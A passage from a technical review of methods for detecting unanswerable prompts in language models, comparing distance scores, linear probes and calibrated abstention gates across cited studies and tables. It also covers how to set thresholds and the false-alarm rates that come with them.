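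The gain of 0.03 is specific to very simple detectors. On four of the combinations, Du and Hu also trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that uses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. It averaged 0.983 in the full space and 0.978 after the removal. Like logistic regression, it can learn weights that cancel familiar variation, so removing that variation first would probably not help on matched data when there are enough labels to train such a classifier.

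Finding the direction required labels. Du and Hu tried four methods that search the remainders for unusual directions without labels, including PCA and independent component analysis, and the best direction reached an AUROC of only 0.675. Unanswerable prompts differ from answerable ones along a direction that doesn't stand out from the rest, which is the same difficulty a plain distance score faces.

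The average also hides large differences between types of impossible question. Across eight models, AUROC was 1.00 for the greatest common divisor of a whole number and an irrational one. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.96 for the inverse of a matrix that has none, and from 0.67 to 0.87 for trigonometric functions at undefined points, such as cot(−540°). A symbol like π can reveal that a greatest common divisor question is impossible, so word cues may contribute to the detector's best results. The detector is weakest on questions that a person would also need a calculation to recognize as impossible.

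### How far the impossibility direction transfers

Du and Hu ruled out some simpler explanations of their results. Prompt length predicts the label no better than chance in either dataset. The direction separated hard answerable problems from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.96 for detecting impossibility, so it does not just measure difficulty.

Transfer to other kinds of unanswerability was uneven. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 on school maths problems with missing information, taken from AbstentionBench, and from 0.59 to 0.90 on FalseQA's false premises. A builder can't know in advance where in such a range a model will fall. These tests replaced the cosine with a plain dot product, which doesn't divide by the length of the remainder. The main experiments also take whichever sign of the score gives the higher AUROC, so a reversed ranking counts as correct. That makes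 little difference at 0.94, but if the transfer tests do the same, some of the lower values could come from reversed rankings.

For missing facts, they took 800 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same paragraph. Here they tested whether pushing the activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour, rather than how well the direction detects unanswerable questions. Adding the direction to answerable prompts made four models treat 4 to 24 percentage points more of them as unanswerable than a random push did. On maths and code, the strongest effects were 33 to 52 points. They couldn't measure the opposite effect reliably because the models almost never abstained on the unanswerable questions without steering, which left zero to four usable cases per model. The weaker effect on SQuAD 2.0 shows that the direction has less control over abstention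 there, but a direction can detect missing facts well without controlling how the model responds to them.

The direction that makes chat models refuse harmful requests probably can't replace a trained impossibility direction, because the two are nearly perpendicular. Du and Hu computed the refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and found that its mean cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.087, or an angle of about 85 degrees. Post-training doesn't seem to cause this separation, since the angle was similar in the base versions of six models.

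The refusal direction and the direction trained on answerability are nearly perpendicular partly because the variation that answerable prompts have in common was removed. In the full space, their mean cosine was 0.24 and the highest was 0.78, mostly because both directions share that variation. The refusal direction also separated possible from impossible maths questions with an average AUROC of 0.83. It therefore carries some information about answerability, though it is a poor substitute for a direction trained to detect answerability.

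The impossibility direction is more closely related to how the models themselves respond to these questions. Du and Hu computed another direction from impossible prompts alone, subtracting the mean activation for prompts the model answered anyway from the mean for prompts where it acknowledged the problem. The cosine between this direction and the impossibility direction averaged 0.40 across six combinations of model and dataset. The model's reply evidently depends on more than the impossibility signal, so an external gate could catch impossible prompts that the model would answer.

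### Subtracting the distances to the two classes

With many examples of both answerable and unanswerable prompts, one can fit a Mahalanobis distance to each class and subtract one distance from the other. This is relative Mahalanobis distance with unanswerable prompts as the background. It reduces to a linear probe if the two classes have equal covariance matrices. Otherwise, it can also use differences in spread, which a linear probe ignores. For two Gaussian classes with known means and covariances, no other score ranks prompts better.

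The subtracted score corrects one failure of plain distance. In the earlier case where unanswerable prompts differed only by having 1% less variance, plain distance tended to give them lower scores than answerable prompts, for an AUROC of 0.37. Because it uses labels, the subtracted score treats a smaller spread as a sign that a prompt is unanswerable, which raises the AUROC to 0.63.

The subtracted score also lacks an advantage of plain distance, which could detect a new kind of unanswerable prompt that lay far away at right angles to the probe's direction. With equal covariances, such a shift raises both distances by the same amount, so the increase cancels and the subtracted score misses the prompt, as a probe does.

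The score is difficult to use in practice because the second covariance matrix is as hard to estimate as the first, and errors in both affect the difference. Compressing the activations first makes the score feasible with fewer labels but may discard the direction that matters.

### Nineteen features under one protocol

The scores so far come from different experiments with different baselines. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same linear probe on 19 kinds of input and compared them under matched conditions. They used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Each dataset supplied 1,000 to 1,221 questions, 80% of them for training. The probes predicted whether the model's answer was correct. Every input came from the generated answer, so these results apply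 only indirectly to a gate that decides whether to abstain before the model answers.

The table shows AUROC for seven of the inputs. The matched column averages all five models, while the transfer columns cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between the matched and transfer columns mean little.

| Input to the probe | Matched data | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
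| Activation averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last token's activation, final layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt against the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Variation between layers, with output entropy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Token distances in every layer | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Token distances with token probability | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Token probability alone | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

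Raw activations and attention patterns are the best inputs when the test data matches the training data. When the format changes, they lose most of their advantage, and an input of three numbers performs better. Two of the numbers measure how much the activation varies from layer to layer. The third is output entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

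By mean rank, the distances came eleventh of 19 on matched data, seventeenth on new datasets in the same format, and last when the format changed. Adding token probability moved them up one or two places, but on new datasets the combination did no better than token probability alone. The extra robustness here therefore came from token probability, and the distances reduced it.

This result does not necessarily contradict Vazhentsev and colleagues, because the two experiments tested different versions of the method. Srey and colleagues used plain distances instead of relative ones, did not include the hybrid, and gave the probe the distances from every layer without compressing them to ten components. Their prompts also asked for only the final answer, and a few tokens per answer give a poor estimate of a large covariance matrix. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments, too, the distances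 did worst compared with sequence probability on short trivia answers.

The distance probe may also have been fitted badly. Its predicted probabilities were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.15 to 0.33 for the inputs without distances. Srey and colleagues fitted the reference distribution on correct training answers and appear to have trained the probe on the same training set. New answers would then look unusually distant, and the probe would classify nearly all of them as wrong. If about 60% of them were right, the average error would be close to the measured 0.62. Anyone using distances as inputs should therefore fit the distances and the regression on separate data.

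Probes trained on compressed inputs can still be unreliable. The determinant of the covariance between layers, one of the two measures of variation, had an average AUROC of 0.53 on matched data and 0.66 when the format changed. Srey and colleagues attribute such jumps to instability. A probe trained on a single number mainly learns which sign to give it, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite signs. The ranking of inputs also changed considerably on Gemma 3 12B.

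In a harder test, they trained probes on all seven datasets together and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The three-number input averaged 0.68 on Qwen3-8B, 0.59 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.66 on Llama 3.1 8B. Output entropy alone, with no training, scored 0.68, 0.61 and 0.66. On these texts, the measures of variation between layers added nothing to the output probabilities. A gate that runs before the answer could use at most the first token's probabilities, so it may not be as robust.

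The choice of labels affects all these comparisons. Srey and colleagues checked automatic correctness labels against a person's judgement on 100 answers per dataset. AlignScore, with a cut-off of 0.5, agreed with the person on 87% of TriviaQA answers but only 60% of SciQ answers, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 98% and 94%. Vazhentsev and colleagues used AlignScore to measure quality on SciQ, where their hybrid made one of its two clear gains under transfer, so their SciQ results may partly reflect how well a score predicts AlignScore's mistakes.

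### How many labels, and how large a probe

On matched data, the probes of Srey and colleagues reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled answers. More labels helped only modestly for informative inputs such as the last token's activation. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved performance mainly on less informative inputs. The larger probes were generally worse under transfer.

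In their test on longer texts, they trained probes on claims from biographies written by Qwen3-8B, using the last token's activation, and tested them on other biographies and on eight further sets of texts. How much the labels helped differed between the biographies and the other sets.

| Probe | Labelled claims | AUROC on biographies like the training data | Average AUROC on eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
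| Linear | 64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Linear | 128 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Small neural network | 128 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Linear | 256 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Increasing the number of labels from 64 to 256 raised AUROC by 0.13 on matching biographies but by only 0.04 on other texts. With 128 labels, the neural network scored slightly higher than the linear probe on biographies but trailed it by a larger margin on the other texts. A builder who has a few hundred labels from one source and expects prompts from several would probably gain more from labeling prompts from the other sources than from adding labels from the first source or training a larger probe.

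## Setting the threshold and deciding when to abstain

AUROC and PRR measure the quality of the whole ranking that a score produces, but a gate applies a single threshold to the score. A builder who has only familiar prompts can set the threshold at a percentile of those prompts' distances. A builder with labels can convert a probe's score into a probability and have the model abstain when that probability is above a chosen value.

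### A percentile of familiar distances

To use a percentile, the builder holds out some reference prompts before fitting the distance score, then computes their distances and takes, say, the 95th percentile as the threshold. About 5% of new prompts from the same source will exceed it. The actual false-alarm rate will usually be between 4% and 6% with 1,000 held-out prompts, but could be from 2% to 10% with 100.

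The threshold can't be set on the same prompts used for fitting. The covariance matrix fits those prompts too closely, so a threshold based on their distances could flag nearly every new prompt.

The percentile fixes the false-alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown. In the idealised calculation with 4,096 dimensions, a threshold with 5% false alarms flags 6% of unanswerable prompts that lie three standard deviations from the answerable mean, and 47% of those that lie 12 standard deviations away. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the builder needs to test it on some unanswerable prompts to estimate the miss rate.

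The false-alarm rate holds only while answerable prompts come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. If a new source raises the distances of answerable prompts by about 1.1 standard deviations, false alarms rise from 5% to 30%. A source that lowers all distances is harder to notice, because it produces fewer alarms and more misses.

### A calibrated probability

Platt scaling converts a probe's score s into a probability that the prompt is unanswerable:

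p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + c))).

The builder fits the two numbers a and c on labelled prompts held out from the probe's training. If a is positive, the ranking of prompts stays the same, and so does AUROC.

The threshold can then reflect the harm each mistake does. Suppose answering an unanswerable prompt does four times as much harm as abstaining needlessly. If p is the probability that the prompt is unanswerable, answering has an expected harm of 4p and abstaining 1 − p, so the gate should abstain when p exceeds 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful.

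This reasoning fails if the probabilities are wrong. They will be too high if unanswerable prompts are rarer in live use than in the calibration set, but a builder who knows the new share can correct this by rescaling the odds.

A new source can also shift the scores themselves, which makes a and c wrong. Refitting them requires labels from that source, as did the new thresholds that restored the performance of Lavi and colleagues' directions. A small sample gives only a rough check. With 200 answerable prompts and a true false-alarm rate of 5%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

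*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* takes this sampling error into account. It chooses a threshold on one labelled set, counts the mistakes on another, and accepts the threshold only if an upper confidence bound on the error rate stays below a limit. For CREPE's forum questions, the limit was answering 15% of those with false premises. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 8 of the 77 such questions in the second set, or 10%, but the upper bound was 18%, so the threshold was rejected.

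The thresholds for the other four models passed, but they let through only 9% to 25% of the questions with sound premises. A builder can therefore limit the harm from a weak detector, but the system may refuse most of the questions it should answer. The guarantee covers only prompts from the same source as the checking set.

### How many abstentions are correct

Users see the system's abstentions, and the share that are correct depends heavily on how common unanswerable prompts are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are unanswerable, and the gate catches 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. Then the data change, and the false-alarm rate rises to 30%.

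| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable prompts flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Answerable prompts flagged | 45 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| All abstentions | 135 | 360 |
| Share of abstentions that are correct | 67% | 25% |

A third of the gate's abstentions are wrong even before the change, because answerable prompts outnumber unanswerable ones nine to one. The change raises that share to three in four. If it had raised all scores equally, the gate would catch about 99% of unanswerable prompts, more than before, but only 27% of its abstentions would be correct.

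A builder can monitor how often the gate fires without any labels. Here the rate rises from 13.5% to 36%, so the builder can tell that something has changed but not what. The rate would also be 36% if the gate's error rates had stayed the same and the share of unanswerable prompts had risen to 36%, but then 91% of abstentions would be correct. Labelling 100 flagged prompts would easily distinguish that case from this one. Misses take more work to find because, before the change, only 10 of the 865 prompts that pass the gate are unanswerable, so a reviewer would have to read about 87 of them to find one.

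### One threshold on four datasets

Kamiński and colleagues tested a calibrated gate on SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. They trained each probe on the kinds of unanswerability other than the one it was tested on. They fitted Platt scaling on held-out prompts from the training datasets and set the threshold at 0.5. When the gate fired, the system returned a fixed abstention message.

The table shows the share of 2,368 prompts on which each system either abstained when the prompt was unanswerable or answered correctly when it was answerable. The instruction is a one-line prompt that tells the model to abstain when it can't answer.

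| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.378 | 0.589 | 0.636 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.378 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.427 | 0.609 | 0.663 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.582 |

The gate scores 0.15 to 0.21 higher than ungated answering but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the instruction. The gain over ungated answering overstates how well the gate works, because half of the prompts are unanswerable. A system that abstained on every prompt would score 0.50, nearly as much as the gate scores on Granite and Ministral.

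The main problem was the threshold. On Qwen and Granite, the two models that Kamiński and colleagues analysed in detail, the gate blocked 94–99% of maths problems, including nearly all the answerable ones. It let through every SQuAD 2.0 question, including those whose passage lacked the answer. Yet within each dataset, the scores ranked unanswerable prompts above answerable ones better than chance in seven of eight cases.

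The maths problems need a higher threshold and the SQuAD 2.0 questions a lower one, so no single threshold can fix this. The best thresholds in a sweep from 0.1 to 0.9 raised Qwen's score to 0.603 and Granite's to 0.549, still below their scores with the instruction. A separate threshold for each source should do better. Setting one normally requires labels, but a builder who knows roughly what share of a source's prompts are unanswerable could flag that share of its prompts, starting with the highest-scoring.

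### Asking for clarification in dialogue

In a conversation, the gate can make the model ask a question instead of refusing. Kamiński and colleagues trained new probes on part of their scripted conversations and applied the gate to the rest. Each time the gate fired, an added prompt made the model ask for the most important missing detail. If any of the details not yet given answered the question, a simulated user then supplied one.

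They compared this gate with one that used the true labels and with consolidation, which uses no detector and restates all the user's messages before the final answer. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | True-label gate | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.764 | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.837 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.598 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.825 |
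| Gemma 4 12B | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.660 | 0.631 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.811 | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.856 |

The probe gate failed the criterion that the researchers had set in advance. It was significantly better than no gate on Granite and Gemma, about equal on Ministral, and significantly worse on Qwen. It never beat consolidation, and it trailed consolidation by 0.144 on Qwen and Granite.

Better detection would not have changed much, because even the true-label gate was at most 0.08 ahead of the probe. The gap was small because the model could correct a premature answer later, as it did in the conversation about muffins. With Qwen, the gate's probability was 0.995 after the user gave the number of trays and 0.793 after the number of muffins per tray, so the model asked a question each time. The probability fell to 0.345 after the price, although the user had not yet mentioned the donation. The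 model answered $144 too early, then corrected this to $108 when the donation came up. Across the benchmark, conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without.

The timing of the questions mattered, since a gate that fired equally often but at random did 0.14 to 0.28 worse than the probe. The content of the questions was a bigger obstacle. In 62–77% of gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining details could answer. Kamiński and colleagues advise against deploying their gates as a safeguard, because simple prompting does as well or better.

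### A gate for database queries

Results are better in a narrower application, text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a database query. An unanswerable question can produce a query that runs without error and returns a misleading number. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) read the activations in a middle layer before the model writes any SQL. Their probe is a four-layer transformer with 19 million parameters, trained on about 300 labelled examples per dataset. They choose its threshold on a development set.

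The probe's average F1 over four datasets was 88.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 88.8% with Qwen3 8B. The January preprint by Ren and colleagues gave 88.5% for both. The probe added about 2 milliseconds, for a total of 54 milliseconds. A prompted DeepSeek model reached 83.2%, but because it is a different model, the comparison doesn't isolate the probe's effect. On SQuAD 2.0, the prompted model scored 87.4%, between the probe's 86.6% and 88.6%. With 300 test questions, those differences could easily be noise.

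On TriageSQL, one of the database datasets, a linear probe had an F1 of 70.4%, compared with 87.1% for the full probe. Ren and colleagues argue that long descriptions of the database's tables hide the few tokens that matter. The low score may have more to do with averaging activations over all tokens than with using a linear probe, because SAPLMA, a simpler network, reached 82.6% on the same dataset.

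The F1 values also come from test sets with many unanswerable questions. On TriageSQL, the probe had 99.8% recall, 77.2% precision and 85% accuracy. If these figures describe the detection of unanswerable questions, they imply that about half the test questions were unanswerable and that the probe wrongly refused about 30% of the answerable ones. At the same error rates, if only 10% of live questions were unanswerable, about 27% of the probe's refusals would be correct. The probe also needs retraining for each new domain.

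### Monitoring a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which gives a detector more chances to intervene. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on 2,000 pairs of SUM problems. The probe reads the activations at the end of each segment of reasoning and averages its predictions over all the tokens so far. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a warning that the problem may lack information, tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it does, and ends the reasoning.

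The original prompt already included an instruction for the models to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable problems, so any gain is in addition to the effect of that instruction. The table shows results on SUM before and after adding the monitor and the intervention.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
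| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose sharply, at a cost of at most 2.5 points of accuracy. On UMWP, it rose from 31–82% to 55–93%.

Both parts of the intervention helped. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the abstention rate was 43.3% with the warning alone and 26.1% with the early exit alone. But the early exit alone produced more made-up answers than no intervention, apparently because the model had to answer without a reminder that it could abstain.

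The probe was a better trigger than the model's own intermediate answers. When the system intervened as soon as the model replied "I don't know" to a request for its current answer, abstention was 42–67% on three models, compared with 61–75% when the probe triggered the intervention. The main comparisons don't include a version that inserts the warning at random points, so they don't show how much of the overall gain depends on good timing.

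Editing activations to improve a model's answers can also change the activation that the gate reads. Luo (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found that such edits degraded a difference-in-means score for passages without an answer. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a small map that reconstructs the unedited activation removed 63% of the interference. The combined system then handled about 75% of questions correctly on a commonsense reasoning dataset, compared with 38% for the original model, and came within 2 points of a system that runs a second, unedited pass.

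### Why detection doesn't make a model abstain

A probe can separate answerable from unanswerable prompts even when the model answers both. In an unreviewed forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe classified SelfAware questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. The model itself abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to answerability. The abstention rates are rough because a small language model labelled the replies and the author checked only 15 of them. Much of the probe's accuracy also comes from how the questions are worded, as in other SelfAware results.

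One explanation is that the information reaches the model's output but is too weak to change the decision. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures the margin between answering and abstaining at the last prompt token. The sign of this margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Margins were lower for unanswerable prompts than for answerable ones, but on average 27% of the unanswerable prompts still fell on the answering side, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in a small Gemma model. Du and Hu found a low correlation between the impossibility and refusal directions, which also fits this explanation.

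A reasoning model can write that information is missing and then answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to check the reasoning for such remarks. After ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises, a Qwen3 model mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. When the researchers trained the models to judge whether a problem was answerable before solving it, the models abstained in nearly every case where they had mentioned the missing information. This training changes the model's weights, which a gate does not, and neither method helps when the model fails to detect that information is missing.

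A gate can trigger an extra instruction instead of a refusal. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports that a model told to check premises challenged both sound and false premises, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when a probe flagged the question tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

### Baselines for any gate

An instruction to abstain requires no labels or access to activations, and it beat the gate of Kamiński and colleagues on single prompts. How well it works depends on the model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested models on 100 questions stripped of the context needed to answer them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never abstained without an instruction and always did with one, while GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions with the same instruction. Every question called for abstention, so the test could not measure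 false alarms, and a system that refused everything would also have scored 100%.

Output probability is the other baseline, and it seems much weaker for unanswerable prompts. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* trained a classifier on the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy of the first token, both of which measure the model's confidence. It also asked the models whether they could answer each question. The table gives the AUROC range across five models.

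| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model's own estimate of whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Activations, logistic regression | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Confidence measures how likely an attempted answer is to be right, and models often answer false-premise questions as fluently as sound ones. A gate that runs before the model answers can use only one of the two confidence measures, the first-token entropy.

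Entropy is a stronger baseline for detecting wrong answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares how well entropy and a probe separate questions the model got wrong in all six answers from questions it got right at least once. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.15 on a LLaMA model and 0.11 on a Gemma model, but the two were nearly equal on a Qwen model (0.877 and 0.879). Entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones.

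A fair comparison between the gate and an instruction to abstain uses the same false-alarm rate for both. An instruction has no adjustable threshold, so the builder should measure how often it makes the model refuse answerable prompts, then set the gate's threshold to match that rate and compare how many unanswerable prompts each catches. If the deployed system will keep the instruction, the builder should also test the gate with the instruction in place, because the extra text changes the activations and the model will already refuse some prompts the gate would catch.
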